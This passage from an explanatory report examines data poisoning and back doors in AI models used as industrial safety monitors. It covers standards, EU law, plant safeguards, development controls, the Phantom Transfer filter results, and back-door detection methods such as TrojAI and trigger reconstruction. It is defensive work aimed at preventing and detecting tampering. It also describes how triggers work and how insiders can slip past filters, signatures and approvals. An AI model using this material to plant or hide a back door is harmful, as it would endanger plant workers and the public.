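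*accidents per year = demands per year × chance that the model misses × chance that the shutdown fails when the model has missed*

If the safeguards fail independently, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00001 a year. An attacker then plants a back door that makes the model miss 80% of demands when the trigger is present.

| Situation | Calculation | Accidents per year | Average interval |
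|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered model, independent shutdown | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| Trigger at every demand, independent shutdown | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.01 | 0.0008 | 1,250 years |
| Untampered model that also controls the shutdown | 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Trigger at every demand, same model controls the shutdown | 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.08 | 12.5 years |

The last factor becomes 1 when the shutdown relies on the same model as the warning, because a miss then makes both safeguards fail. In this example, sharing an untampered model is slightly worse than having a back door in the warning model and a separate shutdown. So a plant's operators have a good reason to separate the two even if they think tampering is unlikely.

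The accident rate also depends on whether the trigger is present when a demand occurs. If it were present by chance at only 1% of demands, the model would miss about 1.8% of all demands. With an independent shutdown, the accident rate would be about 0.000018 a year, less than twice the original rate.

### When someone chooses the moment

These calculations assume that a bearing is no more likely to fail when the shutdown system is out of service than at any other time. An attacker can wait until the system is out of service, which can change every factor in the formula.

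Suppose the shutdown's 1% failure rate comes entirely from planned testing, which takes it out of service for about 88 hours a year. During those hours, it fails on every demand. Someone who knows the schedule, presents the trigger to the model and damages the bearing in that window has an 80% chance of causing an accident, even though the same equipment gave an accident rate of 0.0008 a year.

If the tampered model controls the plant, the attacker may not have to weaken the safeguards. Suppose a back door in a controller creates a dangerous state once a month. Even if a separate warning model and the shutdown each still fail only 1% of the time, the accident rate is 12 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0012 a year, which is 120 times the original figure.

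Adding an estimated number of attacks per year would not solve the problem, because one person's plan doesn't have a stable annual frequency. Bearing failures are also common enough to count, while there is no comparable record of insiders planting back doors in plant models. For deliberate attacks, it is more useful to ask what a particular person could disable. If the engineer who retrains the warning model can also change the shutdown's settings, that person could disable both safeguards. A plant can give those permissions to different people. It can also remove the 88-hour window by stopping the pump while the shutdown is under test.

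### How functional-safety standards treat tampering

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when it has to. The main general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures.

A relay sticking after years of wear is a random failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but engineers can estimate the rate across many relays and reduce the risk with testing and redundancy. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for such failures. For a safety function that rarely has to act, the lowest grade permits failure on 1% to 10% of demands and the highest on 0.001% to 0.01%.

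A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance. It recurs in every copy of the product whenever the same conditions do. Testing a thousand identical units won't give a useful failure rate if the test never reproduces those conditions. IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on disciplined development, review and verification to prevent these failures.

A back door is closest to a systematic failure, since it is part of the model and every copy has it. But methods for preventing mistakes rely on developers trying to get the design right, which a malicious insider is not doing.

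The standard mostly leaves deliberate tampering to others. In the draft third edition, IEC sets binding requirements on malevolent action only for the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to the IEC 62443 series for security. A draft scope published by the British standards body BSI excludes the precautions needed to stop "unauthorized persons" from damaging functional safety. This division of work makes it unclear who should guard against an authorised employee who poisons a training set. A safety team might assume that the security team is handling this, while the security team concentrates on intruders.

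IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. *Safety meets Cybersecurity*, from the electronics manufacturer Phoenix Contact, describes the standard's method of dividing a network into zones according to risk and controlling the connections between them, called conduits. This can stop an intruder in the office network from reaching a controller. It offers less protection against a poisoned model that arrives through an approved update, because conduits are meant to let such updates through.

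For AI specifically, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, distinguishes three arrangements:

- A model can be part of the safety function, in which case poisoning can disable the protection directly.
- A conventional safety function can guard equipment that a model controls. This is the most robust of the three against poisoning, because the guard has learned nothing from data.
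- Developers can use AI to design a safety function that contains no model when finished. Ordinary code review is then possible, but a compromised coding assistant could still introduce a fault.

The testing company Nemko explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that TR 5469 provides guidance, not mandatory requirements. The successor to TR 5469, a technical specification called TS 22440, will include general considerations on how security threats affect the safety of AI systems, according to BSI. It was still a draft in spring 2026, when the comment period for its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, closed on 10 April.

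IEC 61508 is also under revision. The second edition, from 2010, remains current, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC voting on the new Part 2, which adds requirements on common-cause failures, is listed to close on 13 November 2026. The draft scope that BSI published covers some AI software directly, and other AI software only in combination with TS 22440. A manufacturer that wants to put a neural network in a safety function today therefore has to work from drafts, non-binding guidance and an edition published seven years before the first back door in an image classifier.

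### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the technical solutions for these systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The same duty covers tampering with pre-trained components, so a manufacturer that builds on a purchased encoder can't check only its own data.

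The article begins with a narrower requirement, resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and an explanatory recital, reproduced by the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "malicious third parties". A developer's own engineer may be neither unauthorised nor a third party. The sentence on data poisoning doesn't repeat the restriction, so a court or regulator could reasonably read it as covering insiders, but that reading is open to dispute. A manufacturer that plans only for outsiders would be taking both a legal and a technical risk.

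Article 15 also requires appropriate measures against feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An anomaly detector that decides which readings enter its own retraining data could create such a loop, much like the rising alarm threshold described earlier.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, delays the AI Act's high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Annex III areas include critical infrastructure, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions.

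If a manufacturer lawfully sold the first unit of a type before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private water company could therefore buy a new monitor in 2029 that does not have to comply with Article 15. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a supplier retrains a monitor regularly, its exemption could depend on whether a regulator considers retraining a significant design change.

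The Omnibus treats machinery separately by moving the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, to a part of the AI Act's annex where Article 15 does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A pump manufacturer that builds a learned safety component into its product will therefore find its duties on poisoning in the Machinery Regulation.

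The Machinery Regulation as a whole applies earlier, from 20 January 2027, according to the refrigeration contractors' association AREA (2026). Nemko paraphrases one of its requirements, "Protection against corruption", as making safety-related control systems and software immune to accidental failures and deliberate cyberattacks. No test can show that a neural network is immune to every possible trigger, so a manufacturer could more easily argue that a machine complies if a conventional safeguard could stop it whatever the network's output. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the essential safety requirements apply even though harmonised machinery standards for AI do not exist yet. Until they do, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act.

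Several older mechanical principles in the European Union's machinery rules also limit the damage a model can do. If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the device must stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting. Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard. But these rules mainly help when a component stops working or a signal disappears. A poisoned monitor keeps running and reports that the bearing is healthy, so nothing triggers a stop. The emergency stop, which the regulation treats as a backup to other safeguards and not a substitute for them, helps only if someone notices the danger and presses it.

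### Plausibility checks, fixed limits and manual control

The joint principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 are voluntary, but they contain more practical advice for operators than the law does. CISA recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs, defining safe operating bounds, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. It prefers designs that send data out of the control network to the model without a permanent connection back in. Such designs limit what a compromised system can reach, although an operator can still act on its bad advice.

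A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. A simple range check would reject a tank level below zero. A better check compares the level with the flows. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, and water flows in at 0.10 cubic metres a second and out at 0.08. The level should rise by 2 millimetres a second. If the sensor reports a constant level, it will be wrong by 12 centimetres after one minute, and the check can raise an alarm.

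A slow change is harder to catch. If each flow meter can be wrong by 1%, the expected rise in level could be off by up to 0.18 millimetres a second. An attacker who shifted the reported level more slowly than that would stay within the meters' uncertainty, yet after an hour the reading could be wrong by almost 65 centimetres. Tightening the check would cause false alarms whenever the meters drifted.

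| Safeguard | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Impossible values, many broken sensors | A false value within the normal range |
| Rate-of-change check | Sudden jumps | Slow drift, or a replay of an earlier normal recording |
| Comparison with related sensors | Readings that contradict each other | Errors smaller than the sensors' uncertainty, or consistent changes to all of them |
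| Hard-wired limit | A measured quantity that reaches a fixed extreme | Damage that doesn't change that quantity |
| Manual fallback | Faults that someone has noticed | Faults that nobody has noticed, or that develop too fast |

Back doors pose a different problem for the first three checks, because the sensor readings may be accurate. The triggers in the aircraft-engine and power-grid attacks were physically possible, so a check on the model's inputs would probably accept them. To catch the fault, the plant needs to compare the model's conclusion with a separate measurement, such as the temperature of the bearing housing.

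A hard-wired limit works without the model. A float switch near the top of a tank can close the inlet valve when the water reaches it, whatever the level sensor reports and however the model interprets the reading. The switch's setting doesn't come from training data, so nobody can raise it by poisoning past recordings, although someone with physical access could still move or bypass the switch. CISA suggests that as operators gain experience, their software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection that recognises more sophisticated faults. An anomaly detector may well give earlier warnings, and a plant can use one alongside the fixed limit, but replacing the limit would remove the safeguard that poisoning can't affect.

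Manual fallback depends on somebody deciding to use it. A rule that returns the plant to conventional control when the model's accuracy drops won't react to a dormant back door. Operators also need enough time to take over and recent practice to do it well. Restoring the model from a backup may not help, since a backup made after the poisoning contains the same back door. The fallback has to work without the model, and staff have to rehearse it without the model.

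Some hazards have no obvious fixed limit. A growing crack in a pipe may leave pressure, temperature and flow normal until the pipe breaks, so a pressure switch may give no warning. The CEA-List back door targeted a monitor for this kind of hazard and hid defects in 51.8% of tests with a real object on the plate. The main safeguard here is periodic inspection by another method, such as a manual ultrasonic test. If a crack takes 18 months to become dangerous, an inspection every six months gives inspectors at least two chances to find it, while a three-year interval may give them none. A plant that installs a learned monitor and then inspects less often to save money becomes more dependent on the model.

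## Which controls during development prevent or expose tampering?

Controls during development can keep poisoned data out of a model, or at least record who added it, whereas independent safeguards in a plant only limit the harm a poisoned model can do. Most of these controls come from ordinary information security. They work well against someone who changes data after colleagues have checked it, but less well against someone whose job is to produce the data.

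| Control, in order of use | Tampering it stops or exposes | Who can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | Changes by people and agents who have no need to edit the data | The people who do need to edit it |
| Separate data, training and test duties | One person poisoning the data and removing the test that would show it | Two people working together, or a manager over both teams |
| Approval by two people | A change that one person makes alone | Someone whose change looks harmless to the approver |
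| Write-once storage | Editing or deleting stored records | Whoever supplies the records |
| Hashes and signatures | Unrecorded changes to a signed file | Anyone who alters the data before signing, or who holds the key |
| Logs of every transformation | Quiet changes to filtering, scaling or cropping | Someone who can edit the log or give a plausible reason for the change |
| Signed checkpoints | Swapping or editing saved weights | Someone who poisons the data or code behind those weights |
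| Repeatable training | Changes during training that the records don't show | Someone whose poison is in the recorded data or code |

### Access, duties and approval

Least access means giving each person or program only the permissions their work requires. A data scientist may need to read every recording but rarely needs to overwrite one. A coding agent can propose a change to the training code without having permission to adopt it.

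The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It calls on organisations to protect data against insiders as soon as the data comes in. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists owners and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current US taxonomy of attacks, suggests countering targeted poisoning with access controls, checks on the data, and proof of where a dataset came from and that nobody has altered it.

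Banerjee and Aarne suggest having different teams build different data filters, so that no insider understands the whole chain. They acknowledge that this slows people down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who still know how everything fits together. An attacker would also gain the most from recruiting those few people.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve changes to datasets and filters and the release of a model. Approval does little to prevent tampering if the second person sees only a request to "add 50 windows from pump 7". A useful request would show the old and new labels, who made the recordings, and the maintenance log entries for those dates. Even then, the approver probably wouldn't notice a faint tone in the signal. Executives can often override such rules, so a company needs to apply the rules to them too and keep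 a copy of the approval log where they can't change it.

### What a hash proves

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single reading in the file changes the hash, and with a sound method, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But an insider who can edit both the dataset and the list of hashes can update the list to match the altered data. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a secret key, so only someone with the key can sign a new version.

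Suppose an engineer signs the 10,000 pump windows on a Friday. If an insider adds a tone to 50 of them on Saturday, the hash will no longer match on Monday. NSA advises checking a database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, stopping the run and auditing the data. But if the insider added the tone on Thursday, before the signing, the hash will still match, because it only shows whether the windows have changed since Friday.

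A data logger that signs recordings as it makes them would leave little time for anyone to edit the files before they are signed, although a technician could still choose a worn pump as an example of a healthy one.

Some web datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address can replace the content there. The NSA estimates that gaining enough control to poison such a dataset costs about $1,000 in many cases and $60 in some. If the curator recorded a hash of every item, a developer can use the hashes to detect and reject replaced content. Hashes don't help when someone edits Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, because the false text is already there when the curator calculates the hash.

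NSA recommends a signed database that only accepts additions. Each revision becomes a new entry, signed by the person who made it, and the original stays available for comparison. NSA accepts that developers sometimes have to delete old material. Since deletion can also leave a model unable to detect a rare fault, it should require the same two approvals as an addition. An insider who chooses the entries for a training run can leave out rare faults without deleting anything, so the list of chosen entries needs a signature as well.

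Logs rarely prevent tampering, but they help investigators find the step at which poisoned data entered. For training examples written by a language model, Banerjee and Aarne also want a record of which model wrote each one. They consider this critical because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own outputs. But the Phantom Transfer attack also worked between unrelated models, so developers shouldn't limit their checks to data that a model wrote for itself.

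### From signed data to finished weights

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each one together with its data sources, settings and test results, then checking regularly that the model in use matches the approved version. Someone who swaps in another model would need the signing key to hide the change.

A complete record would include the weights, data and random choices at every step of training. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems for the largest models. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 5 trillion weights takes 10 terabytes, and 10,000 copies take 100 petabytes. A vibration classifier with a million weights takes about 4 megabytes per copy at four bytes per weight, so 10,000 copies take about 40 gigabytes. A pump manufacturer can therefore keep a complete record of the classifier's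 training.

If training is repeatable, a second person can rerun it from the signed data, code and settings. If the new weights match exactly, nobody made an unrecorded change during the original run. Large runs rarely match, partly because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Small models on a single machine are easier to repeat. An approximate match is much weaker evidence, because two versions can agree on every ordinary input and differ only when the trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering, and call for more research.

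The rerun should start from the original recordings, not the cleaned training file, so that it also repeats the filtering and scaling. Poison that was already in the originals will produce the same back door both times.

### Second labels, separate tests and planted samples

A second annotator who can't see the first labels may catch false ones, but relabelling everything doubles the labelling work. In the pump example, an engineer would need to inspect about 600 random windows to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 50 altered ones. Maintenance records can narrow the search. Suppose 400 windows are labelled "healthy" but come from the month before a bearing replacement, and all 50 altered windows are among them. A random sample of 25 would include at least one altered window about 96% of the time (1 − 0.875²⁵). The annotator still has to recognise the false label, and relabelling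 can't expose clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct.

NSA recommends that training, development and evaluation data not overlap. A separate test team can go further by making its own recordings. If someone deletes all 30 examples of the rare lubrication failure from the training data, the test team can use its own examples to find that the model misses the failure, provided it reports results for each fault separately. The training staff shouldn't know which cases are in the test. These measures won't expose a secret trigger unless the test team happens to record one.

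Banerjee and Aarne suggest checking whether a filter still works by planting known-bad samples that it should catch. If a filter that normally catches 95 of 100 planted samples catches only 60, someone may have replaced it or tampered with its training data. The developer has to mark the planted samples securely and remove any that get through, or the test will poison the model. An insider who knows which samples were planted can weaken the filter against everything else and still pass the test. Testing a very accurate filter also takes many samples. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99.9% of a given kind of poison, a team would need to plant about 3,000 samples, and the filter would have to catch them all.

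### How much poison gets through a filter

A data filter scores each training example and discards the suspicious ones. One early method that NIST describes adds an example to the training data and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. Many back-door examples would probably pass, because they barely affect accuracy on clean data. Other methods look for outliers, or for clusters in a network's internal representations of the examples. NIST reports that filters work better when a large share of the data is poisoned and less well against stealthy attacks.

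Banerjee and Aarne's calculation shows how accurate a filter would have to be. If 250 poisoned documents must reach training and the filter catches a share r of them, the attacker has to submit this many:

*documents submitted = 250 ÷ (1 − r)*

The table applies the formula to their hypothetical model, which has 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens of training data. It uses their figure of 1,150 tokens per document.

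| Poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker submits | Share of all training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 0.0029% |

Each additional nine in the filter's accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the attacker's work by ten. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports an average of 1,680 tokens per document, and using that figure would raise the shares in the last column by almost half.

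The formula also assumes that the filter never discards harmless text. If it wrongly discarded 1% of that text, it would remove a trillion harmless tokens along with about 287 million poisoned ones, or roughly 3,500 harmless tokens for every poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne recognise this problem and expect even fairly good filters to make the model less capable.

The weakest assumption is that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times as large as any in the experiments. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear how far the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, and 250 documents were too few for the harmful command that Hu and colleagues tested. If poisoning the imagined model took 2,500 documents, the figures in the last two columns would be ten times higher.

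The formula also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently, but poisoned documents in one attack tend to resemble each other, so the filter may catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. A filter that averages 99.9% across many kinds of attack can therefore still miss one kind almost every time. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker chooses the samples before the defender inspects them. Choosing first is much less of a disadvantage for an insider who has seen the filter's code or can watch what it rejects.

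Experiments cast doubt on two pieces of NSA's advice. NSA suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The guidance predates the 250-document study by five months, and later work found that clean data does little against a rare trigger and can even strengthen the back door. NSA also treats a gradual change in performance as more likely to be natural drift and an abrupt one as more likely to be an attack. But a back door may cause no measurable change, and someone who raises an alarm threshold slightly at each retraining would produce a change that looks like drift.

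### Phantom Transfer against 11 defences

*Phantom Transfer* provides the clearest evidence against relying on filters. Draganov and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data with ordinary-looking short answers that made a model favour a chosen subject, then tested 11 defences that work on the data before training. One removed 10% of the examples at random, as a comparison. Two looked for unusual word frequencies, two used a language model as a judge, and one had another model paraphrase every answer. Four looked for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the examples, and the last was a classifier trained on samples of the poison.

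Draganov and colleagues measured the result by asking each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, religion, country or similar. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's subject. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, ordinary data for comparison | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
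| Word frequency, clean version of the same data for comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge that doesn't know the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Outlier and cluster methods (range across the four) | 50% to 72% | 64% to 82% | 49% to 76% | 30% to 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

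The word-frequency filters and the judges caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flagged in clean data. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be chance. But paraphrasing more than halved the attack's success for three of the four subjects, so I think Draganov and colleagues are too dismissive when they call its effect marginal. It didn't help with the fourth subject and had less effect on the larger GPT-4.1. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but it is a weaker defence than that result suggests, because it identified the right one of five classes only about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.

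Every example in these datasets was poisoned, which favoured the attacker. That fits a contractor or insider who supplies the entire fine-tuning set, but not someone who slips in a few examples. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so mixing in data from an independent source should weaken this version. A version with a trigger also survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing when half the data were clean. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

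Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model, preferably with access to its internal workings. They don't suggest abandoning filters, since the word-frequency filter caught every example of a cruder attack that used a conspicuous trigger word, and informed judges caught all the examples in several other hidden attacks. For data written by a model, a developer could also keep a signed record of that model's instructions and have someone else regenerate a sample. Comparing the new sample with the original data might reveal altered instructions that can't be detected from any single answer.

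### Voting on separate parts of the data

Certified defences mathematically guarantee that a limited number of altered training examples can't change an answer. Deep Partition Aggregation, one of those NIST lists, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and decides the answer by a vote across the models, so an altered example can influence only one vote.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer divides the 10,000 pump windows into 25 groups of 400 by serial number and trains one model on each group. For a new recording, 19 models vote "faulty" and 6 vote "healthy". Each window affects only one model, so six altered windows could change at most six votes, leaving a result of 13 to 12 for "faulty". Up to six altered windows therefore can't change this answer, whatever the trigger, but a seventh could. The guarantee applies only to this recording, and a closer vote would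 tolerate fewer alterations. It ensures only that the answer matches the one unaltered data would give, which may itself be wrong.

The insider in the pump example altered 50 windows, which could affect all 25 models. Tolerating 50 altered windows would take at least 101 groups and a vote that would otherwise be unanimous, since 50 changed votes would leave a majority of 51 to 50. Each model would then be trained on only about 99 windows. The 30 windows from the rare lubrication failure could reach at most 30 groups, so at least 71 models would have no examples of it in their training data, and the ensemble might miss the failure even without an attack. The plant would also have to run 101 models on every reading.

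An insider who controls how the data are divided can cancel the guarantee by copying the same altered windows into every group. Someone who controls a step that all the models share can also cancel it. For example, if every model uses the same purchased encoder, a back door in that encoder can affect every vote. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models so that poison affects only some of them, but this works only if the models also have separate data and components.

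### Cost, delay and where a small firm can start

Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these controls impose significant "productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them, but they give no figures. They write for developers of the most capable models and don't propose the same requirements for smaller ones. A small industrial firm has fewer people to divide duties among, but its datasets and models are also small, which makes several of the controls much cheaper. It could start in this order:

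1. Copy every original recording to write-once storage as soon as possible, before anyone cleans or labels it. Later comparisons depend on having an unaltered copy.
2. Hash each training set and each released model. This takes minutes for most industrial datasets. The firm can send the hashes to a customer or outside auditor, so that nobody inside can replace both a file and its hash.
3. Require a second person to approve changes to data, labels, alarm thresholds and released models. If there is only one data engineer, a maintenance engineer can still check a list of changed labels against the repair records.
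4. Give the test recordings to someone who doesn't train the model, and compare the number of examples of each fault with the maintenance log.
5. Have another person repeat the training from the original recordings before an important release. For a small model, this may take a few hours.

Approval can delay an urgent update, so the firm could let one person restore an earlier approved version immediately while still requiring two people to approve a new one. The firm can postpone voting across many models, because it takes more computation for every reading and may make rare faults harder to detect.

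A small firm can't apply these controls to purchased models that were trained elsewhere. NSA recommends asking suppliers of data and models for a formal certificate that their products are free from known compromised data. The certificate doesn't cover poison that the supplier hasn't found, so the buyer should also ask where the data came from, who could change it, and whether anyone outside the training team has repeated the training. NSA also recommends avoiding web-crawled data if an organisation can't vet it properly.

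## Can a back door be found in a finished model and removed?

A buyer who receives only a finished model can't check the supplier's approvals or repeat the training, so they can only examine the model itself. Researchers do this in four main ways.

| Method | What the assessor needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The weights, and usually many similar models known to be clean or tampered | A score for how suspicious the model is |
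| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights, some clean inputs, and an assumption about the kind of trigger | A candidate trigger that someone can test |
| Linear probe | The model's internal activations, and examples with and without the bad behaviour | An alarm while the model is running |
| Behavioural audit | Permission to question the model, and some idea of where to look | A suspected behaviour, with examples |

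### Looking for traces in the weights

Planting a back door changes a model's weights, and the changes can leave a statistical trace. To look for one, an analyst calculates summary figures for the weights in each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values. Using these figures from a collection of clean and tampered models, the analyst trains a much simpler model to recognize combinations that suggest tampering. This detector can check a new model without running the new model on any data.

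Some traces of a back door show up in a single model. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger causes the model to assign every kind of input to one class, that class covers a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its row tends to accumulate large positive weights. If the weights in nine rows each add up to between 9 and 11 and those in the tenth add up to 19, the tenth class is worth investigating as a possible target of a back door.

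Comparing models is harder because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so the same position in each file may hold unrelated weights. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them can help. Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the ROC-AUC score from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.87 for digit-reading networks trained from random starting weights. For one design of street-scene classifier, sorting lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80. Developers had typically fine-tuned the street-scene models from existing ones, so their neurons were probably already in matching order, and sorting only discarded information.

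A back door is harder to hide in a small network that uses all its capacity than in a large one, where it can spread across the spare capacity and leave little trace. This makes detection easier in the small models common in industry, whose makers can also afford to train reference models. In one experiment with small image classifiers, 20 reference models were enough for a score above 0.95.

### Working backwards to the trigger

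Trigger reconstruction searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. In the invented weld example, the assessor takes clean photographs of cracked welds and adds the same faint random pattern to each. The program calculates how to change each pixel of the pattern to make "sound" more likely, adjusts the pattern slightly, and repeats this many times. A penalty on size keeps the pattern small. The assessor then does the same for every other class. Almost any classifier will change its answer if the pattern is large enough, so a class is suspicious if it needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

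Unlike a suspicious weight score, the method gives the assessor something to inspect and test. But it takes far more computation, and it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can also work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class.

BAIT, one of the most successful methods for language models, looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger because words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response to many unrelated prompts. An ordinary model's continuation depends on the prompt, so if one token almost always leads to the same sentence, that sentence may be the output of a back door. The method therefore only works if the attacker chose a fixed response.

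### Seven years of TrojAI

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in February 2019, extended it in 2022 to cover removal as well as detection, and published the final report in January 2026. Competing teams packaged their detectors as software, and NIST ran them on sets of models withheld from the teams. The table shows the best ROC-AUC scores for two weight-analysis methods and for trigger reconstruction in the report's main comparisons. A dash means those comparisons contain no score.

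| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, first test, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second test, 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
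| Malware detection, network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Neither method was consistently the best, and both did poorly on models that look for malware in network traffic. A detector with a score of 0.71 ranks a randomly chosen clean model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen tampered one 29% of the time.

The high scores also depended on familiar conditions. Detectors easily overfitted to the models in a particular round, and adapting a technique from images to text took teams a lot of work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains didn't always carry over to sealed models. The programme covered images, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, so its scores don't show how well a scan would work on a vibration monitor.

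The perfect score for language models needs the most caution because that round included only tampered models whose triggers all had attack success rates above 95%. The evaluators later tested four detectors with perfect scores on 12 tampered models whose triggers all worked less often than that. The scores varied widely, and the lowest was about 0.5, no better than chance. Scores based on only 12 tampered models are imprecise, but a fall that large from 1.0 is too large to dismiss.

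In an earlier round on question answering, detectors held up better against weaker back doors. Most of these back doors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of attack success that runs from 0 to 1, yet the typical detector's ROC-AUC score fell by less than 0.05. The difference may be that the detectors relied on different signals. BAIT relies on the model being nearly certain of the attacker's response, and a weaker back door would reduce that certainty. An attacker may still be satisfied with a back door that works occasionally, as in the earlier example of an agent that meets its trigger 20 times a day.

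### Faults that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues report that natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts mentioned earlier, often caused false positives in TrojAI. Suppose a manufacturer photographed most of its sound welds on a green bench and most of its cracked ones on a grey floor. The classifier may learn to associate green with sound welds. Trigger reconstruction would then produce a green patch that makes the classifier pass cracked welds, just as it might for a planted back door.

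The model is unsafe whether or not anyone meant it to be, so a plant should restrict its use. The manufacturer's next step depends on the cause. If the green bench was an accident, retraining on the same photographs will recreate the fault, and the remedy is to photograph cracked welds on the bench too. If someone planted the fault, the manufacturer also has to find out who did it and what else that person could change. The weights may not show whether the fault was deliberate, because an insider who chose those photographs on purpose would have produced the same model. Records of who selected the photographs, and why, are better evidence of intent.

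### When the trigger is a real object

Early defences were designed for digital triggers and did badly when real objects were used as triggers. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without everyday items such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They poisoned a quarter of the training images for a face-recognition model and tested four defences against the six items that worked well as triggers.

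| Defence | How it works | What it found, by trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a small trigger from the finished model | 0% to 60% of tampered models |
| Activation Clustering | Groups training images by the neurons they activate | 41% to 54% of poisoned images |
| Spectral Signatures | Looks for statistical outliers among training images | 41% to 45% of poisoned images |
| STRIP | Blends each new image with clean ones and checks whether the answer stays the same | 11% to 41% of images with the trigger |

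Neural Cleanse missed every model whose trigger was a bandana or a face tattoo. Activation Clustering wrongly flagged more than half of the clean images. It relies on triggers activating unusual neurons, but a network that recognises faces already represents things like sunglasses, so images with and without the trigger activated many of the same neurons. STRIP, which blends images together, failed because a real object tends to fade into the blended image, whereas a bright digital square stays visible.

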